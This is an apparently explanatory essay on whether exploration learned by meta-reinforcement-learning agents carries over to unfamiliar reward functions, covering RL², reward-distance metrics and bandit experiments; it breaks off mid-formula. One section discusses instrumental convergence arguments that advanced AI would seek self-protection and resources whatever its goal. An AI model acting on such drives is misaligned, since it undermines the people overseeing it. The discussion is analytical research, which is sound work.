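# Whether learned exploration transfers across unrelated reward functions

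## What it means for exploration to transfer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. The program is called the agent, and what it acts on, such as a maze, a video game or a simulated robot arm, is called the environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers, so it defines what the agent learns to achieve. An environment and a reward function together form a task. The same maze can therefore be used for many tasks, since one reward function may reward reaching the north-east corner and another may reward touching every wall.

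Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, define exploration as choosing actions to gain information about how the environment works or what it rewards, so that later decisions improve. Exploitation is using what the agent has already found out. Balloch, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Exploration for Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers who study a single task usually see exploration as a "necessary evil" and consider any exploration beyond what the agent needs to collect its reward wasted computation. They point out that this no longer holds once the task can change, because something useless for the old task may be what the new one requires.

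An agent can learn to explore, because training strengthens information-gathering when it leads to more reward. It is much less clear what happens to that behaviour under a reward the agent never trained on. Two properties could transfer, and an agent could keep either one without the other. Exploration skill is how much useful information the agent gains for the number of actions it takes. Exploration tendency is how readily the agent seeks information, even where the reward does not call for it.

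### How an agent learns to explore

The usual formal model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a reward function R(s, a). An episode is one run of T steps from a starting state. The standard goal in reinforcement learning is to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over an episode. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

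*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) as learning the learning algorithm itself. Training draws one task after another from a task distribution, which gives the probability of each task. An inner loop adapts to the current task from experience of it, and an outer loop adjusts the inner loop so that it adapts better next time. The tasks can in principle be anything, but the survey notes that they usually share their states and actions and differ in their rewards, their dynamics (the rules by which actions change the state) or their starting points.

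The form of meta-RL that matters most here is RL², which Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, introduced. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next and so has a memory. Training runs as follows:

1. The outer loop draws a task and starts a trial, a series of episodes on that one task.
2. At every step the network receives the current state, its previous action, the reward that action earned and a flag that marks the end of an episode. It updates its hidden state and picks the next action.
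3. When an episode ends, the hidden state stays. When the trial ends, it resets.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward over the whole trial.

The agent gets no direct reward for exploring. Training encourages exploration because reward is summed over the whole trial, and what the agent finds out early can raise its reward later. Duan and colleagues give the example of a maze whose walls and target stay fixed for several episodes, where the best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and then head straight for the target. Suppose a thorough search takes 30 extra steps in the first episode and saves 10 steps in each later one. The search adds 20 steps in total over a two-episode trial but saves 10 over a five-episode trial. Training therefore favours thorough search only when trials are long enough for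 the later savings to exceed the extra steps.

Rentschler and Roberts propose three conditions for reward alone to produce exploration. The environment must repeat, so that old information stays useful; the agent must have a memory; and training must connect an early action to a reward that arrives much later. The training objective also shapes what the agent learns. Beck and colleagues observe that leaving the first few episodes out of the score encourages riskier exploration than counting every step. Learned exploration therefore depends on the training conditions even before the reward function changes.

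After training, the weights no longer change. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), which independently proposed much the same method, points out that the agent still adapts, because its activations respond to each new observation and reward. It calls the result a prior-dependent algorithm. The prior is the task distribution, and a trained agent behaves as if every new task came from it. Such training approaches Bayes-optimal exploration, which maximises expected total reward given that prior. An agent can explore almost optimally under its own prior and still explore badly in a task that the prior leaves out.

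### Two hypotheses about what training leaves behind

According to the general-drive hypothesis, training across many tasks gives an agent a general drive to explore, meaning a tendency to gather information whatever the reward function is. The agent would keep exploring even under rewards unrelated to those it trained on.

According to the fitted-habits hypothesis, training produces search routines suited to one reward family, a set of reward functions generated by a single rule, such as "reach cell X" for every X. An agent trained on that family may sweep a room well when some cell in it holds the reward. If the agent is instead rewarded for keeping a pole upright or pressing switches in the right order, it either doesn't sweep or gains nothing from sweeping.

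Watching the agent during training cannot show whether it has learned to find things out or only to find the goal cell. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's actions are optimal in every state it visited during training. In the paper's example, the game CoinRun, the coin always sits at the end of the level, so a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit everything the agent does. Similarly, if every training task hides a goal cell, "find things out" and "find the goal cell" lead to the same actions. Distinguishing them requires a task in which they lead to different actions.

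There are reasons to expect learned exploration to be fitted to the training rewards. Most meta-RL work assumes, as *Meta-World* (2019) does in its problem statement, that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks, and a reward from outside the family breaks that assumption. Beck and colleagues warn that generalising to such a reward is especially hard for RL². Gupta, Mendonca and colleagues (2018) explain in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning of Structured Exploration Strategies* that a method that adapts by continuing to train can at worst fall back on slow, ordinary learning, whereas a recurrent agent such as RL² adapts only by running its network forward and has no other way to improve if that fails.

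The case for a general drive to explore starts from the observation that an agent can come to value for its own sake something that always helped it earn reward in training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a set-up that could detect this. In training, boxes outnumber keys, so every key is useful. In testing, keys outnumber boxes, so an agent that keeps collecting keys after it has enough to open every box has learned to value the keys themselves. An agent could come to value information in the same way if its training tasks had widely different goals, because gathering information might be one of the few things they all rewarded. This is a reason to look for a general drive, but far from enough reason to believe in one, because a network can also learn a separate routine for each kind of task.

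Designers sometimes reward exploration directly, with an intrinsic reward for novelty, or build an autotelic agent, which generates its own goals and trains on them. Either kind of agent may explore simply because its training rewarded exploration, whatever the external goal was.

### The argument from convergent subgoals

Interest in the general-drive hypothesis owes much to an argument about advanced AI that predates these agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain drives, which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes self-improvement, self-protection and the acquisition of resources. He explained the reasoning most plainly in his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), where he argued that a system can achieve almost any goal better with more space, time, energy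 and matter. He did not name information-seeking as a separate drive.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals. In discussing cognitive enhancement, he says that agents will tend to value many kinds of information as a means. But he adds that knowledge takes time and effort to acquire, and that an agent that does not value it for its own sake has no general reason to seek knowledge it cannot use.

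If the general-drive hypothesis were true, trained networks would have at least one of these convergent subgoals as a standing disposition, whatever goal they were given afterwards. An observer could then predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. But the argument for convergent subgoals does not establish the hypothesis, because it concerns what would be useful to an agent that reasons well from its goals to the means of achieving them. A trained network has whatever behaviour its training reinforced, and it may never have learned to make that inference for an unfamiliar goal. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares are sympathetic to the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom but call them primarily philosophical.

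An agent that reasons well would explore under most new rewards even without a drive to do so, because exploring would help. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" for this reason, pointing out that we don't say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though most have good cause to. Exploring in many situations where it is useful is therefore weak evidence of a general drive. Experiments can distinguish the two explanations only where information has no use.

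### Four things that look like transferred exploration

When an agent meets a new reward, moves around a great deal and soon does well, several quite different abilities could explain this behavior. The robot chef that Beck and colleagues use to illustrate meta-RL can help distinguish them. The robot has trained in many kitchens and must now cook in a stranger's home, where the pots are in cabinets and the spices are on high shelves.

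| What carries over | In the kitchen | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Competence at moving about | The robot steers around the table and opens doors cleanly, so it sees a lot | Compare it with a random policy |
| Knowledge of the environment's dynamics | It has worked in this kitchen before and goes straight to the right drawer for a new job | Keep the environment and change the reward |
| Exploration skill | In a strange kitchen it checks the likeliest cupboards first and none of them twice | Change the environment |
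| Exploration tendency | It opens cupboards although everything it needs is on the counter | Set a task where exploring does not pay |

A random policy picks its actions by chance, so it shows how much of an environment an agent would see without learning. The usual measure is coverage, the share of reachable states the agent visits. Beating a random policy is a low bar. Gupta and colleagues mention a walking robot that has learned to get around buildings and does not need to relearn walking to find its way through a maze. Random joint movements mostly end in a fall, so any robot that can walk will seem to explore well by comparison. A stricter baseline has the same ability to walk but picks its directions at random. If the trained agent does better than this baseline, the ability to walk does not explain the difference.

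Knowledge of the dynamics is hard to distinguish from transferred exploration because it can make exploration unnecessary. If the environment stays the same and only the reward changes, an agent with a good internal map can succeed by searching just for the reward, so fast success doesn't show that exploration transferred. Testing the same agent in an unfamiliar environment shows how much the map helped, because any head start the agent loses there came from the map.

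Exploration transfers when an agent's learned way of searching still helps in a new environment where its knowledge of the old one does not. How new the environment has to be depends on what the agent could have memorised. Changing a maze's walls makes knowledge of the old layout useless, but the action "up" still moves the agent up, and doors still open the same way. The reward has to be new as well, or the test shows only that the agent can look for the same kind of reward in a different place. An agent can also fail the test for reasons other than poor exploration. For example, an RL² agent receives its rewards as inputs, so one trained only on rewards of 0 and 1 may fail when it receives a reward of −50, even if it searches well.

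### Why one task must make exploring pointless

None of the controls so far can reveal a general drive, because information may be worth having in all of them. Bostrom gives the standard measure of that worth, the value of information V, which is the expected result of the best decisions made with the information minus that of the best decisions made without it. V is never negative, and it is zero for information that will never change a decision.

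Let V be the reward an agent expects to gain from a piece of information, and c the reward it gives up to get it. An agent that explores only for reward does so when V is greater than c. A general drive to explore can be written as an extra weight b that the agent gives to finding things out, whatever the reward, so that it explores when V + b is greater than c. In most tasks V is large and both agents explore. They can be distinguished by setting V to zero and keeping c slightly above zero, because the reward-only agent then stops exploring, while an agent whose b exceeds c continues and loses reward by doing so. If c were zero, the reward-only agent would lose nothing by exploring, so its exploration would not be evidence of a general drive. A large c would hide a weak drive.

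Existing designs suggest how to build such a task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses a grid with an invisible path to a visible goal, where a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. Exploring risks a restart, and it helps only if the agent remembers which steps were safe. If the path were drawn on the screen, the agent would gain nothing by trying other squares, but stepping on them would still send it back. Rentschler and Roberts vary how long an environment lasts by replacing it with probability 1/n after each episode. Early discoveries stay useful for a long time when n is 30, but when n is 1 the environment changes after every episode and nothing the agent learned about the last one carries over.

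Training an agent at n = 30 and testing it at n = 1 can make an outdated expectation look like a drive to explore. The agent behaves as if the test came from its training distribution, in which environments last, so it may explore because training taught it to treat information as valuable. The agent needs a sign that exploring will not increase its reward, and it must have learned what the sign means. One remedy is to include a visible marker for "this environment ends now" during training with familiar rewards, and then to pair the marker with an unfamiliar reward. However, an agent that loses reward whenever it explores in the presence of the marker may unlearn the tendency that the test is meant to find.

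## How to measure the distance between training and test rewards

Researchers often report that an agent succeeded on "unseen tasks", but the phrase covers very different tests. For an agent trained to reach four squares of a grid, reaching a fifth square and playing chess are both unseen tasks. Success on the fifth square would fit both the general-drive hypothesis and the fitted-habits hypothesis, so it can't distinguish between them. To interpret such a result, we need to know how far the test reward is from the training rewards.

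### A ladder of held-out goals

Suppose an agent has trained in a set of rooms under two kinds of reward, one for reaching a given square and one for holding a ball of a given colour. Its designers could hold out a goal in four ways, from the nearest to the farthest:

1. **A new instance of a trained goal.** The agent trained on squares in the left half of the room and must now reach one in the right half. The rule is the same, and only the square is new.
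2. **A new combination of trained parts.** The agent must hold a red ball while it stands on a certain square.
3. **A new kind of objective.** The agent must visit two squares in a fixed order, or keep a ball from rolling off a ledge. No training reward had this form.
4. **A new objective in a new environment.** The agent must keep the ball on the ledge in a building whose doors and physics it has never met.

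Only a new kind of objective tests transfer to an unrelated reward, whether the environment is old or new. The ladder sorts goals by how a designer produced them rather than by difficulty. For example, reaching a new square at the far end of a maze may be harder than steadying a ball.

Whether a test reward falls inside or outside the training family also depends on how one describes that family. If the training goals are on four squares, the family could be "reach one of these four squares" or "reach any square". A goal on a fifth square is outside the first family but inside the second. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which sorts the existing measures of task similarity, acknowledges that similarity can be subjective and depend on the domain and the purpose of the learning.

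### Distances between two reward functions

Adding up the squared differences between two reward functions is a poor way to measure the distance between them, as Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC*, because the result can be unrelated to how the functions rank policies. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a huge distance, although the same policies remain best. The distance between a very small reward function and its negative is tiny, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

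Potential shaping causes a subtler problem. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for moving from s to s′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping is like calling "warmer" and "colder" to someone looking for a hidden object. Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate terms cancel, and the total addition is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). As T grows, the first term approaches zero, and the second depends only on the starting state, which the agent doesn't choose. Shaping can therefore change the reward at every step without changing which policies are best.

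Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance that ignores both scale and shaping, called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It begins with canonicalisation, which converts each reward function to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

E is the average over states S and S′ and an action A, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. If shaping raises the potential of s, the reward for this move out of s falls, and so does the average reward for moves out of s. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. Changes to the potential of s′ also cancel, and the last term removes any constant added to all rewards.

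EPIC then takes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions, known as the coverage distribution, and turns it into a distance:

D = √(1 − ρ) / √2

The distance is 0 for rewards that correlate perfectly, about 0.707 for rewards with no correlation and 1 for exact opposites. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much reward an agent can lose by optimising one function when the other is the true one, as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that the optimal policies make.

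The measured distance between two rewards depends on how thoroughly someone has already explored the environment, and it can miss differences in places that only a good explorer would reach. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward of a small maze except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Agents trained on Mirage did badly on the true reward. Yet the EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 when measured with transitions from a randomly moving agent, which rarely gets to that spot. With a mixture of random and expert movement, the distance was 0.397.

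In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) raised a different objection, that EPIC's averages pair states at random and so include impossible moves, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward function learned from data is unreliable on such moves. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws the next states from a model of the environment, which keeps the comparison close to possible moves. Some impossible moves remain, and Skalse and colleagues give an example in which DARD assigns a positive distance to two rewards that differ only on moves the agent can never make.

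Skalse and colleagues designed a class of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) to fix these faults. A STARC metric puts both rewards in a standard form, divides each by its size and measures how far apart the results are. One way to get the standard form is to pick any fixed policy, such as moving at random, and let V(s) be the expected future reward from state s under that policy. The standard form is then the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the next states S′ that can follow the action. STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. A small STARC distance is also necessary and sufficient for a small worst-case loss from optimising the wrong reward. A small EPIC distance is not necessary, because EPIC ignores the dynamics. If actions had no effect, every policy would earn the same under any given reward, so the loss would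 be zero however large the EPIC distance.

Skalse and colleagues compared EPIC, DARD and STARC metrics on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The STARC metric closest in design to EPIC had a correlation of 0.856 with the actual loss, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. STARC looks like the best of the three for judging whether a learned reward is safe to optimise.

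All three distances, however, compare rewards as if the agent already knew them. An exploring agent doesn't, so the features these distances ignore by design can be decisive. In a small grid, Gleave and colleagues find an EPIC distance of 0 between a sparse reward and a dense version of it made by scaling and shaping. An agent that doesn't know where the goal is must search for it under the sparse reward, but the dense reward can guide it there step by step. STARC also ignores how a reward varies across the possible results of an action, provided the average stays the same. It therefore treats an action that always gives a reward of 1 as equivalent to one that gives 2 or 0 with equal probability, depending on where the agent lands, though an agent may need several tries to learn the second action's average reward.

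### Why pairwise distance misses the family

Even where these distances work as intended, they can't show whether a test reward belongs with the training rewards. For example, suppose an environment has eight cells, and each reward function gives 1 for arriving at one particular cell and 0 for arriving anywhere else. If the coverage distribution weights arrivals at all eight cells equally, canonicalisation only subtracts 1/8 from every reward, which leaves the correlation unchanged.

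Each reward has a mean of 1/8 and a variance of 1/8 − 1/64 = 7/64. No arrival earns both of two different rewards, so their product is always 0 and their covariance is 0 − 1/64. The correlation is therefore −1/7, and the EPIC distance is

√(1 + 1/7) / √2 = √(4/7) ≈ 0.756

This holds for any two different goals. Suppose the agent trains on cells 1 to 4 and is tested on cell 7. The test goal is 0.756 from each training goal, but the training goals are also 0.756 from each other, so the distances can't be used to tell which goal was left out of training.

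The problem gets worse when the test reward sets a new kind of objective. Suppose the test reward is −1 for arriving at cell 7 and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to avoid the cell instead of finding it. The correlation between this reward and each training goal is +1/7, so the distance is √(3/7), or about 0.655. EPIC therefore places "avoid cell 7" closer to every training goal than the training goals are to one another. But avoiding the cell calls for quite different exploration, because an agent can do perfectly well by staying in a cell it knows is safe and never finding cell 7.

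STARC doesn't help if the agent can step from any cell to any other, because a STARC metric that treats the cells alike assigns the same distance to every pair of goals. In a corridor the distances would differ, but they would depend on the layout of the cells, not on which cells appeared in training.

Zero correlation doesn't work as a definition of "unrelated" either. Skalse and colleagues used it this way when they compared rewards for a simulated robot arm, where they expected a randomly generated reward to be orthogonal to the true one. In the grid, two goals from a single family have a correlation of −1/(n − 1), where n is the number of cells. This is close to zero when the grid is large, so almost any two goals would count as unrelated.

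### Comparing a test reward with the whole training distribution

A measure that distinguishes cell 7 from cells 1 to 4 must use all the training rewards at once. The most direct choice is the probability of the test reward under the training distribution. If training drew cells 1 to 4 equally often, each has probability 1/4 and cell 7 has probability 0.

An agent that followed its prior exactly would search cells 1 to 4, find nothing, and have ruled out every goal it considered possible. Its training didn't determine what it should do next. If the agent goes on to search cells 5 to 8 instead of returning to cell 1, it has learned something broader than its training distribution. In simple bandit problems, one can calculate exactly how much reward an agent loses by having the wrong prior.

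But very different rewards can all have probability 0. Examples are a reward for reaching cell 7, a reward for balancing a pole, and a reward of 2 for reaching cell 1, though the old search would find that last one just as quickly. When goals vary continuously, as with a target anywhere on a floor, each exact goal has probability 0, even in the middle of the training range, so one has to compare probability densities instead. The probability also describes the designer's distribution, which may differ from the one a network has effectively learned.

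Another approach is to compare the behaviour that earns the most under each reward. Skalse and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy makes each transition, with later transitions counting for less. A researcher could find the best policy for each training goal and measure how much of the best policy for the test goal falls on the same transitions. Suppose the eight cells form a corridor and the agent starts in cell 1. The route to cell 7 passes through cells 2, 3 and 4, so it overlaps heavily with the training routes. If the agent starts in cell 5 instead, the route to cell 7 leads right while the training routes all lead left, so they share only the starting point.

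The weakness of this measure is that an optimal policy for a known reward does not explore. It just goes to the goal, as in the later episodes of Duan and colleagues' repeated maze. Comparing exploration would require looking at the states an agent visits before it has found the reward, and those depend on what it expects to find.

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* also lists transfer gain, which measures the similarity of two tasks by how much knowledge of one speeds up learning of the other. That makes sense for choosing what to train on, but it would be circular for testing whether exploration transfers to unrelated rewards, because a reward would count as unrelated only if transfer to it had failed. The gain can also be negative. *FAST* (2025), a paper on choosing source tasks, warns that knowledge from a dissimilar task may interfere with learning the new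 one. For example, an agent that keeps circling cells 1 to 4 would find cell 7 later than one that moved at random.

Recent theory, like the ladder, separates the reward from the environment. *Deep Transfer Q-Learning for Offline Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the difference between the tasks' rewards and the ratio of their transition probabilities. *Transition Transfer Q-Learning for Composite Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses transitions alone, and calls two tasks similar when their dynamics share a core and differ in few details. By that definition, "reach cell 7" and "avoid cell 7" in the same grid are as similar as two tasks can be. Such a measure helps to show whether an environment is new but can't show whether the objective is new.

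### Distance in a task grammar

A designer who generates rewards from a grammar can check directly whether the grammar could have produced the test reward. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes the largest example, XLand, a simulated 3D world of games built at DeepMind. Each goal in XLand uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine predicates, which are simple statements about the current state, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the blue floor". The 212 predicates are formed from the relations near, on, see and hold. The player earns a reward of 1 at every step when the whole expression is true.

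Stooke and colleagues define the distance between two goals as the fraction of the predicates' possible true-or-false combinations on which the two rewards differ. Two independent predicates, A and B, have four combinations. The goals "A" and "B" differ on two of them, so their distance is 1/2. "A" and "A and B" differ only when A is true and B is false, so their distance is 1/4, while "A" and "not A" are at distance 1. Adding a condition to a trained goal therefore changes it less than replacing it does. But any two goals that each consist of one independent predicate are 1/2 apart, whether or not training included them, so this distance has the same limitation as EPIC in the eight cells.

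The distance does carry some information about exploration. Stooke and colleagues define a game's exploration difficulty as the share of combinations in which no player earns a reward, and they prove that two games at distance d differ in exploration difficulty by at most d. The measure is crude because it counts combinations regardless of how hard they are to bring about. For example, holding a sphere is equally difficult on this scale whether the sphere is at the player's feet or at the far end of a maze.

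XLand's rule for holding out games is weaker than the paper's wording might suggest. Stooke and colleagues say that their validation set leaves out games and worlds "within a certain distance" of the test set, but their appendix gives no threshold. During training, the generator rejects a game only if it matches a test or validation game, either exactly or after a consistent swap of the objects' colours. It rejects a world only if it matches a held-out world. The colour check stops an agent from training on "hold the purple sphere" when the test is "hold the yellow sphere", but the rules still allow training on a game that differs from a test game by a single predicate.

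The generated test games are therefore new combinations of trained parts. Stooke and colleagues also wrote 42 tasks by hand, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag, and describe many of them as outside the training distribution or extremely rare in it. These tasks require unfamiliar behaviour, but their rewards come from the same grammar. The agent also receives its goal as an input, so it may have to search for an object or a way to reach it, but it never has to work out what the reward is.

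A new kind of objective would need a reward that the grammar used in training cannot express. XLand's rewards depend only on the current state, so one example is a reward for touching the blue floor and then the grey floor. The player, the floors and the physics could stay the same, but the agent would have to remember whether it had already touched the blue floor.

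## Bandit agents and the best way to explore under a known prior

The multi-armed bandit is one of the simplest tasks in which exploring can mean giving up reward. An agent faces several slot machines, known as arms, and pulls one at each step. Each arm pays out according to its own fixed distribution, which the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the payouts of the arms it pulls. There is nothing to walk around or open, so skill at moving around can't be mistaken for exploration. For some families of bandits, researchers can also calculate the best way to explore and compare a trained agent with it.

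The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward an agent gives up by not always pulling the best arm. If arm a pays μ_a on average and the best arm pays μ*, the regret over T pulls is

R_T = (μ* − μ_a₁) + (μ* − μ_a₂) + … + (μ* − μ_a_T)

where a₁ is the arm the agent pulls first, a₂ the next, and so on. With two arms that pay 0.9 and 0.1 on average, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.8. Some algorithms keep regret low in every bandit without needing a prior, but an agent trained by meta-RL has one, and its exploration depends on it.

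### Exploring as planning over beliefs

An agent with a prior can plan in a Bayes-adaptive decision process, where each state combines the state of the environment with the agent's belief, meaning the probability it currently assigns to each possible task. Each observation updates the belief by Bayes' rule, so learning is a move from one state to another, and the agent can plan for it like any other move. In a bandit with fixed payouts, only the belief changes. If two independent arms each pay either 1 or 0, the agent needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each arm.

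The value of pulling arm a at step t with belief β is

Q_t(a, β) = Σ_r p(r | a, β) [r + γ max_a′ Q_t+1(a′, β′)]

where β′ is the belief after a payout of r. The value is zero once the pulls run out, so the agent can work backwards from the end. The formula has no separate term for exploration, which counts only through the later choices it improves.

Suppose arm A always pays 0.55, while arm B pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The prior treats every probability as equally likely, so B pays 0.5 on average. The agent should choose A if it has one pull left, but start with B if it has two. If B pays, its expected payout rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again; if not, the agent moves to A. This earns 0.5 + ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 0.55 ≈ 1.108 on average, compared with 1.10 for pulling A twice. Pulling A and then B earns only 1.05, because the agent learns about B too late to use the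 information.

The answer changes if the agent is nearly sure that B pays about half the time, as it would be after 49 wins and 49 losses. B still pays 0.5 on average, but another win would raise its expected payout only to about 0.505, which is less than A pays, so with two pulls left the agent should pull A both times. The prior therefore determines how much the agent should explore and when.

The number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of pulls and arms, which makes the direct calculation impractical. For independent arms, the agent can instead compute a Gittins index for each arm from that arm's own record and pull the arm with the highest index. *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner* (2017) points out that this rule is optimal only when pulls continue indefinitely and later rewards count for less. Over a short episode, a trained agent can beat it by exploiting sooner.

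### How closely trained agents match the optimum

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained recurrent networks on ten families of prediction tasks and four families of two-armed bandits, all simple enough that the best solution could be calculated. Each episode lasted 20 steps. For the bandits, they compared total rewards instead of individual choices, because several policies can be equally good. Over 500 episodes and ten training runs per family, the trained agents were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal ones. Runs that behaved differently early in training converged on the same solution.

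Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the two kinds of agent compute the same way. A Bayes-optimal agent for win-or-lose arms stores counts of wins and losses, while their bandit network stored 512 numbers. They trained another network to translate one memory into the other, then checked whether the translated memory still led to the right actions. Translating the network's memory into the optimal agent's worked well, but the reverse was less accurate. They suspect that the network keeps unnecessary details, such as whether a win came before or after a loss. The similarity between the memories is weaker evidence than the match in rewards, since even untrained networks' memories translated fairly well.

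Mikulik and colleagues compared the bandit agents with the Gittins index, which may be a slightly inaccurate benchmark for episodes of only 20 pulls. More importantly, they drew their test tasks from the training distribution, although some tests ran for 30 steps instead of 20. Their results are good evidence that training can produce the best exploration for a given prior, at least in small tasks where the network has enough memory and training converges.

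### What a wrong prior costs in a two-arm example

Suppose that in training, one of two arms always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. One pull reveals which arm is which, so an agent can play optimally by staying with an arm that pays and leaving one that doesn't. In the test, each arm independently pays a fixed 0, 0.5 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent has ten pulls.

The first pull gives a reward of 0.5. An agent that has learned to stay with any arm that gives a reward pulls the same arm nine more times, for a total of 5. A better agent tries the other arm once and then keeps whichever gave the higher reward. The trial pull gives 0.5 on average. Each of the last eight pulls gives 0.5 if the other arm gave 0 or 0.5, and 1 if it gave 1, which averages 2/3. The better agent's expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 8 × 2/3 ≈ 6.33.

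The two agents behave identically if the first pull pays 0 or 1, so the gap is smaller over all test tasks, with average rewards of 6.5 and about 6.94. A researcher who looked only at these averages might miss that the first agent never compares the arms when doing so would help.

Training doesn't determine which mistake the agent will make. The rules "leave unless paid 1" and "stay if paid" lead to the same actions in training, because no training arm pays 0.5. In the test, an agent following "leave unless paid 1" would try the other arm after a first payout of 0.5, but it would then keep switching unless it found an arm that paid 1. It would earn about 5.67 on average. This agent explores more than the one that stays, but it makes poor use of what it finds.

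These training tasks also penalise any general drive to keep exploring. Once the agent has found the rewarding arm, pulling the other arm reduces its total reward by 1 and can't improve any later choice.

### Agents trained on linked and independent arms

*Learning to reinforcement learn* includes a larger experiment of this kind, with five families of two-armed bandits and 100 pulls per episode. Each pull gave a reward of 1 or 0. In one family, the two arms' chances of giving a 1 were independent. In the other four, they always added up to 1, so a 0 from one arm was evidence that the other was more likely to give a 1. The researchers trained agents on each family and tested them on all five. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later used the same families.

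The table shows the regret an agent would build up by choosing at random for 100 pulls, which follows from the payout probabilities. It also shows how the trained agents did on other families.

| Training family | Chance that each arm pays | Regret from random choice | Result on other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Each anywhere from 0 to 1 | 16.7 | Worse on linked arms than agents trained on linked arms |
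| Linked, uniform | p and 1 − p, with p anywhere from 0 to 1 | 25 | Good on linked arms, worse on independent ones |
| Linked, easy | 0.1 and 0.9 | 40 | Good on uniform and hard, worse on independent |
| Linked, medium | 0.25 and 0.75 | 25 | Good on uniform and hard, worse on independent |
| Linked, hard | 0.4 and 0.6 | 10 | Fairly poor on other linked arms, worse on independent ones |

Training on linked arms, whose reward probabilities sum to 1, could harm an agent when it later faces independent arms. Suppose two independent arms give a reward with probabilities 0.6 and 0.9, and the agent starts with the first. If it relies on the link, it will conclude that the other arm's probability is only 0.4 and never try it. It would then lose an average of 0.3 per pull, or 30 over a 100-pull episode, which is twice what it would lose by choosing at random.

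The agents generalised to some extent. Those trained on easy or medium bandits did about as well on hard ones as agents trained on the hard ones, or slightly better. But the arms were still linked in these tests. When the link was missing, the learned way of exploring hurt performance, although the actions and possible rewards were the same. Removing the link is a much smaller change than introducing a new kind of objective, and the resulting failure supports the fitted-habits hypothesis. The results come from the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so they may overstate how well the method works.

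In another experiment from the same paper, an agent gave up immediate reward to get information. There were eleven arms, and each episode lasted five pulls. One target arm, which changed from episode to episode, gave a reward of 5, and nine other arms gave 1. The eleventh arm gave a reward between 0.1 and 1, equal to the target arm's number divided by ten, so a reward of 0.2 meant that arm 2 was the target.

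On the first pull, the informative arm gave an average reward of 0.55, compared with 1.4 for any of the others. The trained agent pulled it anyway and then went straight to the target, which earns 0.55 + 4 × 5 = 20.55 on average. Searching the ten possible targets one by one would earn 11. Thompson sampling, a standard bandit algorithm, searched this way. It draws one possible set of average rewards from its current posterior distribution and pulls the arm that would be best if that set were true. The informative arm is never the best, so Thompson sampling never pulls it.

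This is impressive exploration but weak evidence of a general drive. The informative arm was always number eleven, so the agent could have learned to pull that arm first without learning to look for informative arms in general. Shuffling the arms would help distinguish the two. If the payout stopped encoding the target, an agent that still pulled arm eleven first would lose 0.85 in reward per episode and learn nothing from it. A researcher could call this behaviour a drive only if the agent had some sign of the change.

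### How much reward a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on the damage for Thompson sampling. Suppose nature draws bandits from a prior P, but the algorithm uses P′. Over H pulls, the expected rewards of Thompson sampling with the right and the wrong prior differ by at most

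2H² × TV(P, P′) × B

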